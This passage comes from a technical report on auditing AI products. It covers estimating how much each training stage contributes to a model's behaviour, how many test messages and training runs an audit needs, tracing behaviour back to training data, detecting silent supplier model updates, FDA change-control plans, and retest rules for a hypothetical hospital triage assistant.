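A builder that skips a stage also has to decide what to do with the data for later stages. In the bank assistant's sample record, the fine-tuned model wrote the drafts that compliance staff compared. If the builder reused those drafts in a version without fine-tuning, the fine-tuning would still have some influence on that version. If it generated new drafts, it would be changing the drafts as well as removing the fine-tuning. Either choice can be reasonable, but the audit report has to state which one the builder made.

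Ettinger and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3 by starting reinforcement learning from two checkpoints, one with preference training and one without. They filtered the reinforcement-learning data separately for each checkpoint. The version with preference training did better overall, but the two reached similar scores on tests that the reinforcement learning directly targeted. The effect of skipping a stage therefore depends on which behaviour the auditor measures.

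An auditor with no training budget can sometimes use model versions that someone else has trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 public checkpoints of Olmo 3, including six whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Most of these six were trained on one kind of task, such as mathematics or code, so they differ from the main model by more than the two missing stages.

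Skipping a stage also means less training overall, which could explain part of the difference. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by holding the computing budget fixed. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the paper's hardest unfamiliar tasks. Skipping pretraining makes little sense, because the later stages could not produce a working assistant without it. A more useful test would replace part of the pretraining text, for example by correcting the information about one drug. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that removing data, giving it less weight and replacing it are different changes, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not apply to the others.

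#### When stages interact

The effect of a stage can also depend on what follows it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers in which one group's opinions outnumbered another's. They used five sequences of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, because with only one sequence they could not separate the current stage's effect from those of earlier stages. All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration was weakest when reinforcement learning came after preference training, and much stronger when those two stages were reversed.

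A stage can leave a trace even when skipping it barely changes the model's choices. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a model that had learned a charter of rules in mid-training. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, its choices differed from a control model's by only 8%. A version that reasoned in writing often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in mid-training, and then made the choice that the later training had taught it to prefer. The charter could still affect the model's choices under a different prompt or after a later update.

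### How many messages and training runs a test needs

The difference between 12% and 11% is small enough to be chance. A standard formula gives the number of urgent messages that each version would have to sort:

messages per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 16,000

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket measures how much the two miss rates vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference between them. By the same formula, about 290 messages per version would be enough to distinguish miss rates of 18% and 10%.

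Only urgent messages count towards the 16,000. If they were as common as hazards in Basu and colleagues' Medicaid study (8.25%), a hospital would have to collect about 194,000 messages to test each version.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own independent set of messages. Giving both versions the same messages can mean the test needs far fewer of them, because only the messages on which the versions disagree help distinguish them. If they disagreed on 5% of the messages, about 3,900 urgent ones would be enough.

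More messages can't remove the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method that they had measured. They give a formula for the number of runs that a fair comparison needs:

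runs per version ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation between runs, Δ (delta) is the difference to detect, and 1.28 gives 90% power. With a σ of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Neither was feasible for them. These numbers are rough because their σ comes from only three runs.

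If the hospital assistant's miss rate had a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point between runs, the builder would need about 16 runs per version to detect a 1-point effect at 80% power. With one run of each version and enough messages, an auditor can establish that those two models differ, but not that fine-tuning caused the difference. A builder whose training takes 17 chip-hours could realistically repeat a run 16 times, but a supplier is unlikely to repeat its pretraining that many times to test for a 1-point effect.

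### Estimating a stage effect without retraining

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate the stage effect from a detailed record of the original training run. Their method, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from potential outcomes, a framework that statisticians use to study medical treatments. A patient who takes a drug would have had some other outcome without it, but nobody can observe both. Here the treatment is a training stage. For a test message x, the stage effect is:

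τ = γ(x, θ_final) − γ(x, θ_skip)

θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters. θ_final is the finished model, and θ_skip is the model that would have resulted if every update in the stage had been left out and all other updates had gone ahead. γ (gamma) measures performance. The researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If x is "chest feels funny since last nite" and the right label is emergency, a positive τ (tau) means that the stage made the right label more likely.

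Nobody has θ_skip without retraining, so the method works it out from the updates. For each batch of examples, the training software calculates a gradient, G, which shows how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then changes the model as follows:

new v = μv + G + λθ

new θ = θ − η × new v

v is the velocity, a running total of recent gradients that keeps the parameters moving in a steady direction. μ (mu) is the momentum, which sets how much of the old velocity remains. λ (lambda) is the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

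To estimate the effect of one update, the method first takes the exact change that it made to the parameters and the velocity, Δθ and Δv. It then carries this change through every later update. A small change in the parameters alters the gradients that follow, so each later update can shrink, enlarge or redirect it:

new Δv = μΔv + (H + λ)Δθ

new Δθ = Δθ − η × new Δv

H is the Hessian, a table of how much each gradient changes when each parameter changes slightly. The researchers combine these two lines into a matrix they call the propagator, and each later update has its own. E is what remains of Δθ after the last update, and it estimates the difference this one update made to the finished model's parameters.

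The next step turns a difference in parameters into a difference in behaviour:

estimated effect of one update = ∇γ(x, θ_final) · E

∇γ is the gradient of performance on message x, evaluated at the finished model. It measures how much the log-likelihood would rise or fall for a small change in each parameter. The dot means multiplying each entry of ∇γ by the matching entry of E and adding the results. The estimate for the whole stage is the sum of the estimates for its updates.

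Suppose a model with one parameter is trained without momentum or weight decay, and one update raised the parameter by 0.10. If η × H is 0.02 at every later update, each one shrinks that difference by 2%, leaving about 0.036 after 50 updates. If the log-likelihood rises by 5 for each unit of the parameter, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.036, or about 0.18.

E does not depend on the message, so the builder can calculate it once and answer each of the auditor's later questions with a new dot product. But H comes from the path that training actually took, so the estimate becomes less accurate the further the model would have departed from that path without the stage.

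### How the estimates compared with retraining

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by retraining small models with a stage left out. For each stage, they calculated the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across a set of test examples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the actual effects.

The researchers first tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one test they added a single 4 to training data that had none, and in another they mislabelled several batches. They also trained a model in three stages on upright digits, digits rotated by 45 degrees and digits rotated by 90 degrees. The method's average correlation was 0.9456, compared with 0.9417 for their adaptation of DVEmb, a method for tracing the effects of individual training examples. DVEmb scored very slightly higher on the mislabelled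 batches and the upright digits.

Three harder tests each had three training stages with different data. The CelebA model predicted from photographs whether celebrities were blonde. For CivilComments, the researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 to detect toxic comments, using comments that mentioned a different religious, racial or gender identity at each stage. They trained the X-ray model to detect enlarged hearts, using images from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam.

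| Test | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Zhang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | Zhang and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Zhang and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The new method did better in eight of the nine comparisons, and DVEmb did better on the first X-ray stage. The high scores are encouraging, but correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. Estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true values if they were all ten times too large or all too high by the same amount. The researchers also calculated the correlation separately for each stage, so a method could score well and still rank the stages wrongly.

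Another experiment comes closer to what an auditor needs. The researchers divided a CivilComments training run into ten stages and estimated how much each one taught the model to associate toxicity with mentions of religion. The association weakened when they retrained without the three highest-scoring stages and grew stronger when they retrained without the two stages with negative scores. They got similar results on CelebA, where the unwanted association was between hair colour and gender. The scores therefore identified stages that pushed the model in the expected direction, but these results don't establish that the sizes of the scores were right.

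All of these models were classifiers, which choose a label and don't write text. The X-ray model started from weights trained on everyday photographs, and the researchers trained only its final layer, on 1,000 images per stage. None of the experiments included alignment training. The tests are reasonably similar to the hospital assistant's sorting task, but much less similar to the bank assistant's letter writing.

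### Why early stages are hardest to attribute

Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ × L × D² × e^(2ηΛ(K − s))

D is the combined size of the changes that the stage's updates made. L reflects the curvature of the training error and the performance measure. η is the highest learning rate, and Λ (capital lambda) describes how quickly small differences grow during training. The stage's first update is number s and the last update of training is number K, so K − s is how much training took place from the start of the stage onwards.

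The exponent is the main problem for early stages. If 2ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential term is about 2.7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end, and about 22,000 for one that began 10,000 updates before the end. Pretraining comes first and makes enormous changes, so both K − s and D are large. Fine-tuning shortly before release should be the easiest to attribute.

The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. It also doesn't reliably predict which stage will have the worst estimates, since the last X-ray stage had a lower correlation than the two before it. The proof doesn't fully match the score, because it carries changes forward only through updates outside the stage, while the score also carries them through the stage's own later updates. An auditor can use the formula as a rough guide to which estimates to doubt, but not as a margin of error.

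#### Records and cost

The method needs the gradients, the optimiser's state (here, the velocity) and the settings from every update. A few saved checkpoints are not enough, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to reconstruct the missing steps approximately. A builder that wants to use the method has to record this data from the first update, and a hospital would need to require this in its contract.

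The full calculation is impossible for a large model. The propagator has twice as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so for a model with 30 billion parameters it would contain about 3.6 × 10²¹ numbers. Practical versions treat each layer separately or follow only part of the model, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

The largest language model in the timing tests had 410 million parameters, but the researchers trained only a small add-on with 788,000 parameters. Training on 8,000 examples took 979 seconds normally and 1,049 seconds with recording, while attribution took 1,497 seconds. For an image model that they trained in full, recording took about six times the ordinary training time. The researchers leave open whether the method can work on foundation models.

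#### The optimiser and reinforcement learning

The equations describe an optimiser called stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Developers of large language models almost always use a different one, AdamW, which also adjusts the step size for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the stage method, measured how much this mismatch matters when tracing individual training examples. At the lowest learning rates they tried, switching to equations that matched AdamW raised the correlation between their estimates and the results of actual retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. At the highest rate for Llama, the corrected method reached only 0.28.

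Reinforcement learning probably causes a further problem, because the method assumes that later updates would have used the same examples even if the earlier stage had not happened. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so without the earlier stage it would have written different answers and received different scores.

#### Faulty data spread through a stage

The method works best when the faulty examples are close together. In a test with deliberately poisoned images, it clearly identified the bad batches when each batch was either entirely clean or entirely poisoned, but it could not separate the worse batches from the better ones when every batch contained a mixture.

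Builders normally shuffle their data, which would spread the hospital assistant's wrong labels from one kidney clinic across the whole training run. The method might still estimate the overall effect of fine-tuning, but it would be little help in identifying the clinic as the source. For a product this small, retraining without the clinic's messages would be simpler and more convincing. The estimates are more useful when an auditor has dozens of stages or data sources to screen and wants to test only the most suspicious ones by retraining without them.

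### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A builder who knows that fine-tuning caused a fault still does not know which of the 40,000 messages to correct. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Many use influence functions, which start from one checkpoint and estimate how the model would change if a single example had slightly less weight in training.

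Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the training run the builder has saved. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods' predictions with the results of retraining GPT-2 400 times. MAGIC, which works backwards through every training update, had a rank correlation of 0.983 with those results. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, had a correlation of 0.387. EK-FAC and TrackStar, influence-function methods that use only one checkpoint, scored 0.257 and 0.184. If a supplier releases only its final weights, a builder can use MAGIC on its own fine-tuning but not on the supplier's stages.

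The more accurate approach can work on larger models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to its knowledge of hazardous biology. Retraining without the top 10% raised the model's error on that subject by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. Their software can also trace a behaviour with no single right answer, such as a misleading refusal letter. Another model scores sample letters for how misleading they are, and the software looks for the training examples that made the high-scoring letters more likely.

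An example can have a high influence score without containing the fault. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether three influence methods could find those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the pattern or fact. If an auditor ranked the hospital's messages by influence score, the top of the list might contain messages about chests in general as well as the mislabelled ones, so someone would have to read them.

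Adding up individual scores can also give the wrong answer for a group. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in which removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general language ability. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because the document scores mixed up toxic passages with common words and harmless oddities.

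*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that an example's influence changes during training, whereas influence functions treat it as fixed. Text that helps a model learn the word "dog" early in training may later make it harder for the model to tell a poodle from a terrier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates were only weakly related to what happened when researchers changed the data. An auditor should therefore use influence scores only to shortlist suspect examples, then ask the builder to correct or remove them and retrain the model.

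### Comparing features inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights can also use a crosscoder to compare what happens inside two checkpoints. A crosscoder works like the sparse autoencoder that revealed GPT-4o's "toxic persona", but it covers two or more models at once. It gives them a shared list of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, and measures how strongly each model uses each feature. If only the later checkpoint uses a feature, the stage between the two checkpoints may have introduced it.

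In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on three models: a base model, a fine-tuned copy and a copy trained with reinforcement learning on the same data. The three models shared most features. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller and more gradual changes. Switching off a small group of features in the reinforcement-learning model made it worse at tasks outside its training, and strengthening the same features in the base model improved it. This experiment is much better evidence of a cause than the list of features alone.

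Crosscoders can make features look new when the base model already had them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma 2 model. Most of the features a standard crosscoder listed as exclusive to the chat version were also present in the base model. The standard training method rewards the crosscoder for keeping its description short, so it can drop a weak feature from the base model's side or list the same idea under two entries. A different training method largely fixed the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar effect in an artificial example, in which an apparent difference between models depended partly on how many entries the tool had.

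*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a separate feature list for each stage, then matches the lists. This can reveal a feature that changes gradually, which a shared list might average away, but it works only if the models have the same architecture.

Whichever tool auditors use, they need to compare against the right starting model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that the base model mostly determined how concentrated a model's internal activity was. An auditor who measured only the finished model could easily mistake this inherited property for an effect of reinforcement learning.

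Internal evidence can also differ from behaviour. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* examined one Olmo 3 run in which the model's recall fell from 59% to 51% during reinforcement learning. A probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, showed no clear decline. The model may still have held the information but stopped using it. For the hospital, the missed messages matter more than whether the assistant internally recognised them as urgent, so a test of the outputs should follow a feature comparison.

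### Cause and blame

A stage effect describes what would have happened without some of the training. Legal and moral blame also depend on what people knew, what they promised and how much care they took. Suppose retraining shows that fine-tuning made the hospital assistant miss more urgent messages. The builder ran that stage, but the hospital supplied the nurses' labels, and the nurses may have followed a triage protocol that everyone accepted at the time. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage can reflect many earlier choices about data, labelling and infrastructure.

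A company can also be careless without changing the final result. If it never checked the labels but alignment training happened to correct the resulting errors, the stage effect would be close to zero. A hospital would still have good reason to complain, because alignment training might not correct such errors in the next version.

Skipping stages one at a time can even make every stage appear blameless. If the supplier's data and the builder's data would each have been enough to teach the assistant that vague chest symptoms are routine, removing either stage leaves the fault in place. Both stages then have a stage effect of zero, and each company could accurately say that its work made no difference. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts have held a party liable in such cases even though the house would have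 burned anyway. The Shapley value is a rule for sharing the effect and would give each stage half, but a court or contract may use a different rule.

Regulators can assign responsibility without settling the cause at all, as the FDA does when it expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device.

In a dispute over the hospital assistant, the builder would prefer the 1-point figure and the hospital would prefer the 8-point one. Their contract can prevent some of that argument by stating in advance which comparison counts, how many times the builder must repeat the training, and who pays. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a company could disclose only favourable results, or use an auditor's feedback to hide a problem better next time. The auditor should therefore choose the stages and test messages, keep some of the messages secret, and report every comparison that the builder ran.

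## Auditing again when the model changes

An audit describes a product as it was when it was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four commercial models on the same investment decisions in September 2025. Within a year, suppliers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth still had the same name but no longer made the same decisions.

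### What can change, and where it shows

| Change | Where the records show it | What monitoring might show |
|---|---|---|
| The builder adopts the supplier's new version | A new starting checkpoint in the builder's training record | A sudden shift in the mix of labels on a known date |
| The supplier redirects an old name to a newer model | The supplier's changelog, but often not the model's responses | The same shift, with nothing in the builder's records to explain it |
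| The supplier changes the hardware, filters or default settings behind the same model | Usually nowhere | Different answers to fixed test prompts |
| The supplier withdraws the version | A retirement notice | Failed requests |
| The builder retrains | A new training entry and hash | Different results on the tests run before and after training |
| Someone edits the prompt or the retrieved documents | Their version history, if anyone keeps one | Changes concentrated in the topics that the edit covers |

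*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new model versions, prompt edits and updated documents can alter a product without a visible change to its code. A hospital that reviews software only when the code changes would miss these changes.

### Catching a silent update

A supplier's silent update is the hardest change to notice, but auditors can watch for one cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hosted models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages from 24 requests with those from the previous 24 and looked for unusually large jumps.

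Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model), none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, so a builder gains little stability from an open model if another company runs it. Two of the hosting companies told the researchers they could not share details.

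Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Also, only 23% of the working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried on one large gateway supplied the probabilities it needs. For the others, *You've Changed* (2025) offers a test that compares samples of the model's text. An alert from either method is a reason to run clinical tests, but it does not show that the product has become worse.

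Some variation is due to chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change, but one failure is weak evidence for that. But *AI in respiratory care* found no day-to-day trend in six models' answers over a week, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a large, lasting drop as normal variation.

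### How much updates change behaviour

The best financial evidence comes from Facchini's experiment, in which each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. GPT-4.1 received identical prompts a year apart under the same dated model name. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. No single difference was significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, but the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks later detected no further change.

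DeepSeek's newer model showed the same bias in a different way. Among the founders it funded, the older model offered those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the rest. In the newer model that gap was only about €9,000, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A bank that retested only the amounts would have thought the bias was mostly gone.

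Medical exam scores have generally held steady or improved. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4's score on 191 multiple-choice questions rose from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) reports that newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT performed about as well as older ones on China's medical licensing exam.

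These averages are only partly reassuring. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy and still make a model fail cases that the old version got right, and that no single signal predicted which cases would fail. The old version's weak spots don't reliably show where the new one will fail either. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, GPT-4o's scores by topic closely predicted GPT-5's, but the older Gemini's scores barely predicted Gemini 2.5's. An auditor therefore has to compare the two versions message by message.

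When a retrieved document changes, the model may not fully act on the new text. According to *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), models could recognise that a guideline had changed and still give the outdated recommendation. Explicitly instructing them to prioritise the updated guideline reduced the problem. If the hospital replaces its triage protocol, the auditor should test the model on messages for which the old and new protocols require different answers.

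### What suppliers promise

A builder can often pin a version by requesting a fixed model name instead of a general one that the supplier redirects to newer models. Four of the six companies whose terms Facchini examined offer this. Only Anthropic promised without restriction that a pinned model would stay the same, but the promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

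The table gives the terms on 29 October 2026. The quotations are Facchini's summaries of the contracts.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to a tested model | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months (3 for specialised variants) | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, with shutdown on 14 January 2027 | "no model-specific clause" |
| Google | None | Gemini 3.7 Flash: requests redirected to 3.8 from 8 October 2026 | "May discontinue any API at any time without liability" |
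| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice | "reasonable prior notice before discontinuation, no day count" |
| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks (3 days for redirects) | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from the shared service on 14 May 2026 | "No stability guarantee absent an order form" |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 | "the 60-day commitment is documentation, not contract" |

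OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their own policies state, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. A model can also be withdrawn temporarily, as Claude Fable 5 was from 12 June to 1 July 2026. It returned with the same weights but a new safety filter, so an audit that recorded only the weights would have seemed up to date despite the change.

The builder should try to negotiate a pinned version, enough advance notice of changes to finish retesting, and a period when both the old and new versions run. A builder that holds the weights and runs the model itself does not depend on a provider's promises about these things.

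### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Changing an authorised medical device can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on these plans. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain the process:

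1. **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes that it can verify. It states whether each will be automatic or manual, and whether every site will receive it.
2. **Protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer describes the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks. It also explains how it will release and monitor the update, and when it will go back to the old version.
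3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and then of all the changes together.
4. **Review.** The FDA considers the plan as part of the marketing submission for the device.
5. **Use.** If a later change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, it records the change in its quality system. Otherwise it will usually need a new submission.

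For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but it couldn't use that plan to add a new kind of prediction. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

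Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

A plan suits a builder that retrains on its own messages, because the builder chooses the data and the date. It is poorly suited to a supplier's update, because the builder would have to describe a change the supplier may not have designed yet, using training methods the supplier may never disclose. The builder would also have to promise a way back to an old version that the supplier could withdraw. A plan for "any newer version that passes our tests" may be too broad. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not permission for unrestricted model replacement, and Hall Render considers it an open question how plans could accommodate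 foundation-model updates.

The EU has a similar arrangement with a similar uncertainty. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### What the FDA has asked about suppliers' updates

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA distinguishes manufacturers' changes to a model from the model's gradual evolution and from third-party suppliers' updates. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering approaches that range from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes could stay within the quality system, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*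 (2026). In Question 24, it asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate suppliers' updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms.

The manufacturer could use its tests from before the device went on sale as a baseline and repeat them after a change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring the FDA might expect: periodic repeat tests, clinicians' review of a sample of real cases, and checks for declining performance. Lenz points out that current rules require verification after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift without one. Innolitics has suggested nightly tests to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. It sells this kind of work, but the suggestion is sensible for a hosted model.

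A reasonable compromise would let a builder document the change internally when a pinned replacement passes the original tests, and require FDA authorisation when the replacement fails a test or changes what the product does. Requiring authorisation for every update seems unworkable, since a builder can't wait for it if the supplier switches models with three days' notice. But a note in the builder's files would be weak protection for patients whose messages a new model sorts.

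### How banks handle a changed model

Banks don't usually need a regulator's permission to update a model. Ongoing monitoring under SR 26-2 could take months to reveal a faulty scoring model, because the bank has to wait for defaults. To check its assistant, the bank can compare new letters with the scoring model's main factors straight after a change.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) explains how a supplier's release can escape a bank's change control: the bank didn't make the change, so nothing prompts a review. The paper proposes suspending an affected AI agent immediately and reinstating it only after a new validation. That is sensible after an unannounced update, but a bank that has pinned the old version can keep using it while testing the new one. For insurers, *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends pinning the version, repeating a standard set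 of tests after any change, and recording the model version and settings with every output. The same record would let a bank find every letter that a faulty version wrote.

### A retest rule for the hospital assistant

Suppose the invented hospital assistant misses 12% of urgent messages, and the hospital decides that 15% would be unacceptable. If 8.25% of its 10,000 weekly messages are urgent, as in the Medicaid study, a rise from 12% to 15% would mean about 25 more missed messages a week.

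During the first audit, the hospital should save the test messages and the assistant's answers, because the supplier may withdraw the old version before anyone can run it again. After a change, the new version sorts the same messages, and only those on which the two versions disagree count:

urgent messages ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of disagreements ÷ drop²

Here 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks only for deterioration, and 1.28 again gives 90% power. Their sum is 2.925, so if the versions disagree on 10% of urgent messages, the hospital needs 2.925² × 0.10 ÷ 0.03², or about 950 urgent messages. Clinicians would have to label about 11,500 ordinary messages to find that many.

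The hospital then counts the messages that only the new version missed and subtracts those that only the old version missed. It halts the new version if the result is greater than:

1.645 × √(number of disagreements)

If the two versions disagree on 95 messages, the limit is 16. When the new version misses 57 messages that the old one caught and catches 38 that the old one missed, the difference is 19, so the hospital should stop using the new version. It should then return to the old version or, if that is no longer available, have nurses sort the messages.

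A result of 16 or less doesn't prove that the new version is safe. Before an optional upgrade, the hospital should have good evidence that the miss rate has risen by less than 3 points, which here means a result of 12 or less. If the result is from 13 to 16, it should keep the old version and test more messages.

The smaller tests below look for a 10-point drop and assume that the versions disagree on 15% of cases.

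| Test | Cases | Halt if the new version has |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 950 | A net 17 or more extra misses |
| Harmless messages | 950 | A net 17 or more extra false alarms |
| Urgent messages from one group, such as dialysis patients | 130 per group | A net 8 or more extra misses |
| Urgent messages in which the patient insists that nothing is wrong | 130 | A net 8 or more extra misses |
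| Life-threatening messages that the old version got right in five runs out of five | 300 | Any miss |

If a new version failed on 1% of life-threatening messages, testing 300 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This rule will sometimes stop a harmless update, but missing a heart attack is worse. Failures on the other tests should be interpreted more cautiously, because ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. If only one small test fails, and narrowly, the hospital should delay the update and repeat that test with new messages.

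| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any of the supplier's training stages | Every test, after the builder has repeated its fine-tuning and preference training on the new model |
| Something unknown, after a silent-update alert | The life-threatening messages the same day, and every other test within a week |
| The builder's fine-tuning | Every test, after the builder has repeated its preference training |
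| The builder's preference training | Every test except those for particular groups, unless the urgent-message result is worse |
| The system prompt | Urgent, harmless, insistent and life-threatening messages |
| The triage protocol | Life-threatening messages, plus 130 to which the old and new protocols give different answers |
| The self-harm filter | Messages that it should catch, plus the harmless messages |

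After a protocol change, clinicians must relabel the affected test messages before the assistant is retested, or it will lose marks for following the new protocol. The hospital should also replace part of the test set each year, because patients' messages change and a builder that has seen the old ones could train the assistant to do well on them.

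## Judging whether an audit can be relied on

Few hospitals or banks will run all these tests themselves. Most will have to decide how much to trust a report from an outside auditor, often one the builder hired. That depends on what the auditor could examine, how independent and competent they were, how much of the product's history they covered, and whether anyone else can check their findings.

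Strength in one of these areas can't make up for weakness in another. Even an excellent engineer can't find out which credit files the invented bank assistant was trained on by typing questions into it for a week. An engineer with all 40,000 of the hospital assistant's training messages still needs a clinician to recognise a wrong urgency label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a lead auditor bring in specialists where necessary and take responsibility for the whole audit.

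### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each token. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers how the company built the model, including its training data, code, documents and internal test results. Auditors may also interview staff.

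| Access | Questions about stages that it can help answer | What the auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
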